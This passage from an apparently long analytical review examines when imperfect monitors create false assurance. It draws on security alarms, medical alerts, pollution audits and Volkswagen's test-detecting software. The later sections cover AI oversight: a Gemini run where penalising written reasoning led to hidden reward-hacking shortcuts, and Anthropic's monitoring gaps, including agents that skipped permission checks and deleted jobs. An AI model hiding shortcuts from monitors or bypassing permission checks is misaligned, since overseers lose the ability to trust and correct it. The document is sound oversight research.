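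*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes similar shortcuts. Analysts skim for the highest severity ratings, trust the tool's rating without checking it, or write rules that suppress a whole category of alarm. Each shortcut creates a blind spot that a skilled attacker can exploit. There is little field evidence on what would help. Only a small share of the review's 87 main studies tested a remedy at a working centre, and most of the others used public datasets or simulations.

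People judge alarms fairly well when they examine them. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees real alarms from their own security operations centre. The employees correctly told real problems from false alarms in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification. A manager who reads only the written reasons would therefore find it hard to tell whether a correct decision came from sound judgement or luck.

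Hospital researchers have measured the response to alarms more directly. In 2015 Bonafide and colleagues published an analysis of 210 hours of video from a children's hospital, where monitors sound an alarm if a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but nurses may also respond more slowly when they are busy with very sick patients, who set off more alarms.

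### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card records and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside experts' analyses.

The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of Target's checkout terminals with software that copied card data. That day they also installed software to send the data out of the company. Target's detection system, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alarm when they installed this software and again when they updated it on 2 and 3 December. Antivirus software from another company had detected suspicious behaviour on the same server around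 28 November.

The attackers began to copy the data out on 2 December, about two days after the first FireEye alarm, so Target had time to prevent the theft. Its security team did not act. The FireEye system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but the team had not allowed it to. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the US Department of Justice contacted the company.

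Alahmadi and colleagues add that Target had bought the system for $1.6 million months earlier. A security team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which ignored it. Alahmadi and colleagues also note that most security teams avoid automatic deletion because they expect false alarms and don't want to disrupt the business. Earlier false alarms can therefore weaken both human and automatic responses to a real alarm.

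The Senate Commerce Committee report on the Target breach offers alert fatigue only as a possibility. The alarm had the uninformative name "malware.binary", and staff might have dismissed it if the system often raised alarms. The report does not give the number of other alarms they received that week, so the breach is not proof that a flood of alarms made Target less safe.

There is also no evidence that Target would have done better without the system. The attackers got in through a contractor with weak security and reached the checkout terminals because Target had not properly separated the parts of its network. Both weaknesses would have existed without the FireEye system, so although Target would have saved $1.6 million, the theft would probably have happened the same way.

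The system would have done harm if it had displaced something better. Visa had warned retailers about this kind of attack in April and August 2013, and Target's own security staff had raised concerns about the checkout terminals. Buying the detector made the company less safe if it led managers to set those warnings aside, or if the money would otherwise have paid for a better separated network. The public record does not show whether either happened. An outside assessor had certified in September 2013 that Target met the card industry's security standards, and that certification may have given the company more false assurance than its alarms did.

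A single famous case is also a biased sample. The breach became well known because the alarms sounded and nobody acted, while attacks that staff stop after an alarm rarely make the news.

### When findings outrun repairs

Even a correct alarm that people believe does no good until someone fixes the problem. In 2026, AI systems became very good at finding flaws in software, and the people who maintain that software struggled to keep up. These systems search code rather than watch an AI model, but they depend on human follow-up just as a monitor does.

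Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by its AI models. In a critical review, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed.

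A backlog does not mean the search did harm. The flaws already existed, attackers can also use AI to look for them, and some repairs may have been under way or missing from the ledger. The search could do harm if attackers learn of a flaw before users get the repair, or if maintainers work on minor flaws and neglect serious ones. VulnCheck found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. The total number of recorded flaws more than doubled, so the number exploited roughly doubled too. The figures can't show how many of those attacks would have happened anyway.

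There is better evidence that false reports can lead people to drop a safeguard. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, paid people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. He had seen the share of correct reports fall from above 15% to below 5%. The project still accepts reports, but careful researchers now have less reason to send them.

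Organisations with more staff can benefit from the same large number of flaw reports. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and that the company attributes the volume to language models. The value of finding another flaw depends on how many flaws an organisation can repair.

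### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Prompt treatment can save a patient with sepsis, so many US hospitals use software that calculates each patient's risk and alerts staff when it is high. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released one such model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

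A study of the Epic Sepsis Model used the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) even though it flagged 18% of all stays, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. The model's AUROC was 0.63, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes as substantially worse than the figure Epic had reported. Its precision was 12%, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter on medical errors.

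The most useful measure of the alarm's benefit is the 183 cases it caught that doctors had not, about one for every 38 flagged stays. The model flagged 843 cases in all, but doctors had already treated the other 660 with antibiotics in good time.

A small drop in doctors' attention would cancel this benefit. If doctors acted on every alarm, they would catch 183 more cases. They would lose as many if the alarm made them less attentive and they overlooked 183 more of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, a fall of about 11 percentage points in their detection rate for those patients. The study did not measure whether doctors' attention slipped, so it does not show that the alarm did harm.

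Epic disputed the results, arguing that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests in which the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

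Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. For each health system, they chose a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Precision per visit | Alarms per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
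| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one at every hospital. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases or get far more alarms than it expected. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its precision was not the highest because sepsis was rarer among its patients.

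Most alarms were still false. In a simulation, silencing repeat alarms for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alarms, but the remaining ones were no more likely to be right. In the first hour, the model also could not reliably score patients without a blood count, and this excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan from the test.

Neither evaluation measured whether patients did better with the alarm than without it, but a randomised trial at MetroHealth did. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care, either alone or with a sepsis alarm that also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alarm and 3.0 hours without it. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alarm group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the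 other group.

MetroHealth was using Epic's original model in those years, so a model that performed poorly at Michigan appears to have helped patients elsewhere. The trial was small, covered only one emergency department, and tested the alarm together with the pharmacist's involvement. But it is the only one of these sepsis studies with a proper no-alarm group.

### Mammography aids in routine use

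In an earlier experiment with a difficult set of mammograms, readers who used a computer aid found fewer cancers than readers without one. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined the effect of such aids in ordinary clinics. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 US clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics began using an aid during that time, so the study could compare their results before and after, and use the other 36 to measure how results changed without an aid.

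| At the seven clinics that adopted the aid | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.4% | 84.0% |

With the aid, the clinics recalled about 31 more women and performed about three more biopsies per 1,000 mammograms, but found only 0.05 more cancers. The rise in the share of cancers detected was not statistically significant. Across all 43 clinics, AUROC was 0.871 with the aid and 0.919 without it. The aid seems to have made the doctors more willing to recall women without making them much better at telling who had cancer.

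Critics pointed out that seven clinics provide few cancers to count, so the study could have missed a real improvement in detection. Doctors were also still learning to use the aid, and some may have given its marks more weight than they would with experience. Clinics later replaced film with digital images, which might have made the aids more accurate.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) addressed most of these criticisms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when doctors were familiar with the aids. Doctors detected 85.3% of cancers with the aid and 87.3% without it, and they found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The study did not find the increase in false alarms that Fenton and colleagues had found.

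The more troubling result came from 107 doctors who read some mammograms with the aid and some without. Their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Because the doctors were compared with themselves, differences in skill between them can't explain the result, but differences between the clinics where they used the aid and those where they didn't might. The confidence interval also only just excludes no effect. With those reservations, this is some of the best field evidence that an approximate aid can make experienced people miss more than they would without it.

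Newer aids did much better in the Swedish MASAI randomised trial, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, where two doctors read every mammogram, or to screening where a system first gave each mammogram a risk score. One doctor then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening with the system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, with almost the same rate of false positives and 44% fewer readings.

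The software was far more accurate than the aids of the 1990s, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the new way of dividing the work. But the design avoids one danger of an approximate monitor, because a doctor still looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores.

### Unaided skill after months with an aid

Regular use of an aid may also change what people can do without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors there used it for only some examinations.

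The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

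The drop may have occurred because doctors who get used to waiting for a mark on the screen search less actively when there is none. But the centres also became much busier, performing 1,382 examinations in total, with and without AI, in the second period, up from 795, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so the drop may reflect a change of habit they could quickly reverse.

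In the same period, AI-assisted examinations found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% in examinations without AI and 28.4% before the system arrived. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be chance. Someone who compared only the two later figures would conclude that the aid helped, even though detection with it was no higher than before the system arrived.

This complicates the evidence from randomised trials, which generally favour these aids. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 trials with 18,232 patients and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.0% of patients when they used an aid and 35.9% when they did not. If the doctors in some trials had already grown used to AI, they may have done worse without it than they would have before, in which case the trials would overstate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility but do not show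 that it happened.

### Fewer and better alarms

Several organisations have reduced the burden of false alarms without giving up detection. In 2014 Whalen and colleagues described a heart unit at Boston Medical Center that had about 88,000 audible alarms a week. Staff removed minor warnings that nobody acted on, widened the limits for heart rate and upgraded the alarms that needed an immediate response. The number of alarms fell by 89%, to about 10,000 a week, and the unit reported no harm from missed events. The study had no comparison unit, but the drop was so large and fast that the new settings almost certainly caused it.

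Security teams can make similar changes to the rules that set off their alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that three kinds of rule create much more work than others: those that look for indirect signs of an attack, those that repeat the same alarm without limit, and those that do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The researchers applied their design principles at a working security centre and reduced the workload without losing coverage. More general rules also created more work, so some trade-off between coverage and workload remains.

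Another approach combines many weak alarms before anyone sees them. Roelofs (2024) tested such a model at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It identified all 592 known attacks in the alarm data with two false positives, so more than 99% of its alarms were real. This shows that the model can sort alarms well, but not that it catches every attack, because an attack that set off none of the underlying tools would not be in the data.

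### Agreement and disagreement with the laboratory

Field and laboratory results agree most closely on response times, which get longer when many alarms are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) asked two groups to judge simulated security alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group took 40% longer, much as the nurses responded more slowly after many needless alarms, but it did not miss significantly more real attacks. Slower work may do little harm in an experiment where everyone finishes the task, but at a centre with thousands of alarms a day, it means that people never open some of them.

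An earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, described in the same paper, suggests that people keep their habits after the conditions that formed them change. Participants practised on alarms of which either 52% or 12% were real, then all judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had practised with fewer real alarms detected fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. Analysts at the supercomputing centre had years of practice with alarms of which only 0.01% were real, so the effect on them could be larger, though nobody has measured it.

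The evidence on missed cases is less consistent. Lehman and colleagues compared the same doctors with and without an aid, and their results fit the laboratory finding that people overlook what an aid fails to flag. Fenton and colleagues found no drop in detection in the clinics' first months with an aid, when the harm came from unnecessary recalls and biopsies. In security, relaxed checking may matter less than the experiments imply, because no team could read all its network traffic without alarms. Other tools or people's own searches would still find some attacks, though.

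Remedies also looked less effective in laboratory experiments than in practice. The experiments kept the task the same and gave people general warnings to be careful, which did little. Boston Medical Center, MetroHealth and the Swedish screening programme changed who received an alarm, which alarms sounded or how many people read each case, and all three reported better results.

The experiments end too soon to detect any loss of unaided skill. If the Polish result holds up, an organisation that switches off a monitor after several months may do worse than it did before installing it, at least until people regain their old habits. A trial that turns the monitor off for a few weeks would then make it look more useful than it is. To find the true baseline, an organisation would have to measure how well people work before installing the monitor.

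## Field evidence on adaptation to a monitor's gaps

Polluters, car makers and AI models in training respond to checks, so Good's assumption that nobody reacts to the signal fails for them. It holds for tumours, which is why a mammography aid can miss the same kind of cancer for years without making that cancer more common. Those being monitored can exploit a blind spot when they have a reason to avoid alarms, can learn where the blind spot is and can easily shift their behaviour into it.

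Even when a factory cuts pollution only on monitored days, the monitor isn't necessarily worse than none. Suppose a factory releases 10 tonnes of soot a day and a monitor runs one day in six. If the factory cuts its soot to 4 tonnes on that day and changes nothing else, the six-day total falls from 60 tonnes to 54. The reading is misleading, because the daily average is 9 tonnes, but the monitor has still reduced pollution. If the factory makes up the lost production on the other days, the total returns to 60. It exceeds 60 only if catching up is dirtier than normal production, or if officials who trust the low reading relax some other safeguard.

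To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the monitor. Such measures exist for air pollution and car emissions.

### Air monitors that run every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long let many local sites measure soot and other particles only every sixth day to save money. The agency estimated in 1993 that this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. It publishes the monitoring dates before each year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

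Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured other pollutants, mostly on the six-day schedule, but had no legal limit to enforce. The gap was larger in counties at greater risk of violating the annual standard. It was more than 7% when particle pollution in the previous month had exceeded the standard, and there was no gap when pollution was far below it.

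The size of the gap also depended on how much it cost polluters to respond. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at about 60% of capacity and can probably shift production between days. Coal power plants often run around the clock, so adjusting to the schedule would cost them much more. Local governments, which face penalties if their county breaks the standard, also seem to have responded. On monitored days, they were about 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy.

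Because five days in six were unmonitored, average pollution across all days was about 1.3% higher than the average on monitored days. In the counties closest to breaking the law, where pollution was 7% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, the overall average was nearly 6% higher than the monitored average, so the monitor readings were most misleading there.

Zou could also estimate what happened without a monitor, because 490 of the sites closed. After a closure, pollution rose on the days when the site would have been running and hardly changed on other days. Overall, it rose by 0.87% compared with similar sites that stayed open, which is not statistically significant. Polluters therefore seem to have reduced pollution on monitored days without moving it to other days. The monitoring achieved less than it appeared to, but it was not worse than none. A county that passed because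 of flattering readings escaped stricter rules, but it would also have escaped them with no monitor. Because the Clean Air Act stayed in force and other monitors kept running after a site closed, this evidence shows the effect of having one fewer monitor, not of having no monitoring.

Later work suggests that monitor outages are a problem as well as fixed schedules. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) describes an EPA Inspector General report that found soot was about 4% higher when some daily monitors were down and 9% higher when sites that measure every third day were offline. This is harder to interpret than Zou's result, because an event like a fire could both stop a monitor and pollute the air.

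Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors shut down more often when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. An agency that runs its own monitor can create a gap in monitoring instead of having to find an existing one.

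### Plants that choose and pay their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a pollution audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports too much pollution may lose a client. Many audits sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors did not always take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a reform on 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A random half of the plants got auditors who were assigned by lot and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. The auditors knew that each had a 20% chance of a repeat, but not when one would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on their accuracy. The other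 plants kept the old system.

Repeat measurements at plants under the old system showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particle pollution, when 59% were. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants under the reform than at plants under the old system, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

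The experiment compares a corrupted monitor with a better one, and every plant had audits, so it can't show whether the old audits were worse than none. They probably did little harm because hardly anyone believed them. The regulator thought they were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, and it had its own inspectors. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for reports that changed very little. The same false reports would be much more dangerous if a regulator sent fewer inspectors because it trusted them.

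### The Volkswagen emissions test

Volkswagen exploited a much wider gap. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in some of the company's diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, puts their number in the United States at nearly half a million. Regulators discovered the software after researchers at West Virginia University independently measured emissions in 2014, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

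The contrast with the air monitors fits the idea that cost affects how much polluters adapt to a monitor's gaps. A factory loses some production when it cuts pollution for a day, while software can switch a car's emission controls on and off at almost no cost.

Whether the test was worse than no test depends on what regulators would have done without it. Every vehicle sold in the country needs an EPA certificate that it will meet the emissions standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. If companies could have sold diesel cars without any check, these cars would probably have polluted just as much, and the test only failed to stop them. But if regulators would have kept untested diesels off the market, the test did harm, because it let nearly half a million dirty cars onto the road. Similarly, the team in Whitmeyer's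 example would have held back every AI system if it had not had a weak monitor.

Buyers may have relied on the certificates too. If some chose these diesels over cleaner cars because they believed the results, the test increased pollution even compared with unregulated sales. To show this, researchers would need to estimate what those buyers would otherwise have driven and account for any reductions the test caused in pollution from other companies' cars.

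### When predictable checks beat random ones

The economist Edward Lazear showed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that making checks unpredictable, the obvious remedy for a known gap, can backfire when there are too few checks.

Suppose 10 police patrols each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and a driver caught speeding pays a fine of 30 units. If the police announce the patrols' locations, drivers slow down on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90. If the police keep the locations secret, speeding on any mile carries a 10% risk of a fine, or an expected cost of 3 units. Drivers will then obey the limit on the whole road if they gain less than 3 units per mile from speeding, and on none of it if they gain more.

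| Driver's gain from speeding, per mile | Miles obeyed with no patrols | Miles obeyed with announced patrols | Miles obeyed with secret patrols |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 units | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 units | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Ten secret patrols deter a driver who gains little from speeding far better than ten patrols that drivers know about, but they have no effect on a driver who gains 5 units. To deter that driver, the police would need 17 secret patrols, which would raise the expected fine to 5.1 units. With only 10, they do better to concentrate the patrols where drivers know about them. Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools. Students who find learning hard may study only if they know exactly what the test will cover, while a less specific test leads able students to study more.

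The police can also combine the two approaches. If they announce that all 10 patrols are somewhere on one 50-mile stretch, the risk there is 20% per mile and the expected fine is 6 units, so even the driver who gains 5 units obeys the limit for 50 miles. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) similarly found in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that occasional periods of intense policing can be the best use of limited resources, and Belgian police traffic data supported their theory.

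In this example, patrols are never worse than no patrols, because drivers don't speed more on some miles to make up for slowing down on others. The example also treats all miles alike, but where a single failure could be disastrous, protecting 10 miles helps little if the other 90 are left open. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, found that regular inspections are best when effort mainly brings success sooner, and random inspections are best when effort mainly delays a breakdown. Most safety work is closer to preventing breakdowns, which favours random checks if there are enough of them to deter.

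Random checks can be hard to carry out. Zou notes that air monitors with filters need field visits and laboratory work, so staff would need advance notice, and a random schedule drawn up a year ahead might leak to local polluters. Checking more often may be easier. At sites that measured every third day, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a gap at the sites far from any daily monitor.

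### A penalty that spoiled a warning signal

Training can lead an AI model to behave in ways a monitor misses, even when no one is looking for gaps in the monitor. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to take a shortcut (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended).

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

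Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions, as opposed to its reasoning, rose by 26% during training. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably increased. Even a monitor that recognised every mention of a shortcut could have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end.

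Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a higher score. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 points on average, and the penalty takes away 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Training then discourages shortcuts that the model mentions, which earn 0.5 points, but still favors those it doesn't mention, which earn 1. A larger penalty would not change this, because it would still apply only to what the model writes. To make honest work the best option, the developer has to stop shortcuts from earning points, for example by fixing the task or its scoring.

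Before the penalty, the model gained nothing by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, so the reasoning was a fairly good guide to its behaviour. With the penalty, shortcuts scored better when the reasoning didn't mention them. Training can favour unmentioned shortcuts for that reason alone, even if the model doesn't understand that anyone is monitoring it or intend to deceive them.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, because models can also take more shortcuts as they learn what scores well. The accidental penalty clearly made the signal less reliable, but the model may have behaved no worse than it would have without the penalty. Other researchers who deliberately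 put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning also found that the reasoning became harder to monitor.

Google uses the accident to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can still use the reasoning to find and repair tasks that reward shortcuts. But if they keep adjusting the training until the warnings stop, they can create a weaker form of the same pressure, because the warnings may stop before the shortcuts do. The risk grows when a company also cites the absence of warnings as evidence that its model is safe.

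## Reports and outside reviews of monitoring at AI companies

Some AI companies now publish risk reports or safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. A company may cite as evidence that it has a monitor, that the monitor covers a lot of activity, or that the monitor did well in tests. This evidence creates false assurance when the people deciding whether to deploy a model give it more weight than it deserves.

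### How a monitor enters a safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, assesses several catastrophic risks from its models. One is misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers intend, for example by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic breaks this risk into parts and treats each part as a product:

risk = (chance that the misalignment exists) × (harm it would cause) × (share of that harm that nobody prevents).

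A monitor can lower estimates of both the chance that serious misalignment exists and the harm that misalignment would do. Misalignment seems less likely after the monitor has run for months without finding a serious case, and people can prevent more of the harm if the monitor would catch harmful actions in time. Both inferences are reasonable, but anyone who overestimates the monitor's detection rate will make both estimates too low.

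Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful tendency, then runs a monitor for months without an alarm. For simplicity, assume that the monitor never raises false alarms, and that its detection rate is both the chance it would have exposed the tendency by now and the share of future harm it would prevent.

| Detection rate | Chance of the tendency after months of silence | Share of harm not prevented | Product |
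|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90%, as the developer believes | 1.1% | 10% | 0.11% |
| 40%, the true rate | 6.3% | 60% | 3.75% |

The developer underestimates the risk by a factor of about 34. Even the second row is probably too optimistic, because the monitor is likely to keep missing a tendency it has missed for months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes this objection to Anthropic's cautious claim that people would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. He argues that people are unlikely to have limited the harm from a problem they hadn't noticed. Anthropic also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models were good at hiding what they do.

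For harm that people can reverse, Anthropic relies on repetition. A model would probably need many attempts to do serious damage, and people could step in after detecting just one. If a monitor covers a share c of the attempts and detects a share q of those it covers, the chance of detecting at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − cq)ⁿ.

With c at 25% and q at 40%, the monitor catches one attempt in ten on average. If the misses are random, as the formula assumes, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 65% after ten attempts and 96% after thirty. If every attempt falls in the monitor's blind spot, the chance is zero regardless of the number of attempts.

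People may also see a risk report's conclusion without ever seeing the evidence behind it. In a release document for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to the August report for the reason. A reader who sees only that rating can't tell how much it depends on monitoring.

### What Anthropic discloses about its monitoring

Anthropic's main internal monitors are two Claude models that read records of other models' work after it is finished. They look for deception, sabotage, attempts to weaken security or safety work, and attempts to avoid oversight. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the monitors cover all records of one kind from the most common agent tools, but only a small fraction of a percent of some other traffic. A second stage removes common false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read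 about 50 records a week.

Anthropic tested both stages. As Mowshowitz reads the results, the first stage detected most of the test cases, while the second cut false alarms about 185-fold but lost many real cases, including most of them in two tests.

That may still be a good tradeoff for people who can read only 50 records a week. If the second stage keeps 40% of the real cases and one in 185 of the false alarms, the ratio of real cases to false alarms rises 74-fold. But a safety argument has to use the detection rate of the whole cascade. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful cases and the second keeps 40% of those, the system catches only 36% of the harmful cases in the records it covers.

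A member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, notes that the search found several new weaknesses and that Anthropic has since fixed some.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring misses some of its agents' work, in partly predictable ways, and has other weaknesses. It left the details out of the public version. When Anthropic prompted its recent models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, their answers did not include the ones that most concerned the company. This is reassuring only if the models did not withhold weaknesses they could identify.

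Monitors that read records afterwards can't stop irreversible actions. For those, Anthropic relies more on safeguards that act immediately, such as restricted computing environments and classifiers that block certain actions.

In one lapse at Anthropic, agents ran without logging or monitoring on computers with very sensitive resources. An employee had given an agent an open-ended task, and because of outdated instructions, it started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered the agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because no record exists.

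Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the lapse. But when it published the report, its monitoring still didn't cover every employee and every use of such computers. In a later update on its security work, the company says it has extended monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents.

The lapse shows a gap in coverage, but not that the monitoring system did harm. These agents would have been just as free to delete the jobs if Anthropic had no monitoring at all. The system would have contributed to the deletion only if somebody had allowed the task, or left the outdated instructions in place, because they assumed a monitor was watching.

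Another lapse came closer to false assurance. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between Anthropic's models and outside contractors who rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so for almost a year the absence of flags was no evidence that these conversations were safe.

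When Anthropic later searched the stored conversations with another classifier, it found no sign of worrying misuse. It also raised its biological risk rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low". In the original rating, Anthropic had credited its safeguards with protection that 133 million exchanges lacked. Nobody has shown that this mistaken belief led to a worse decision, such as giving contractors access they would not otherwise have had.

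### METR's reviews

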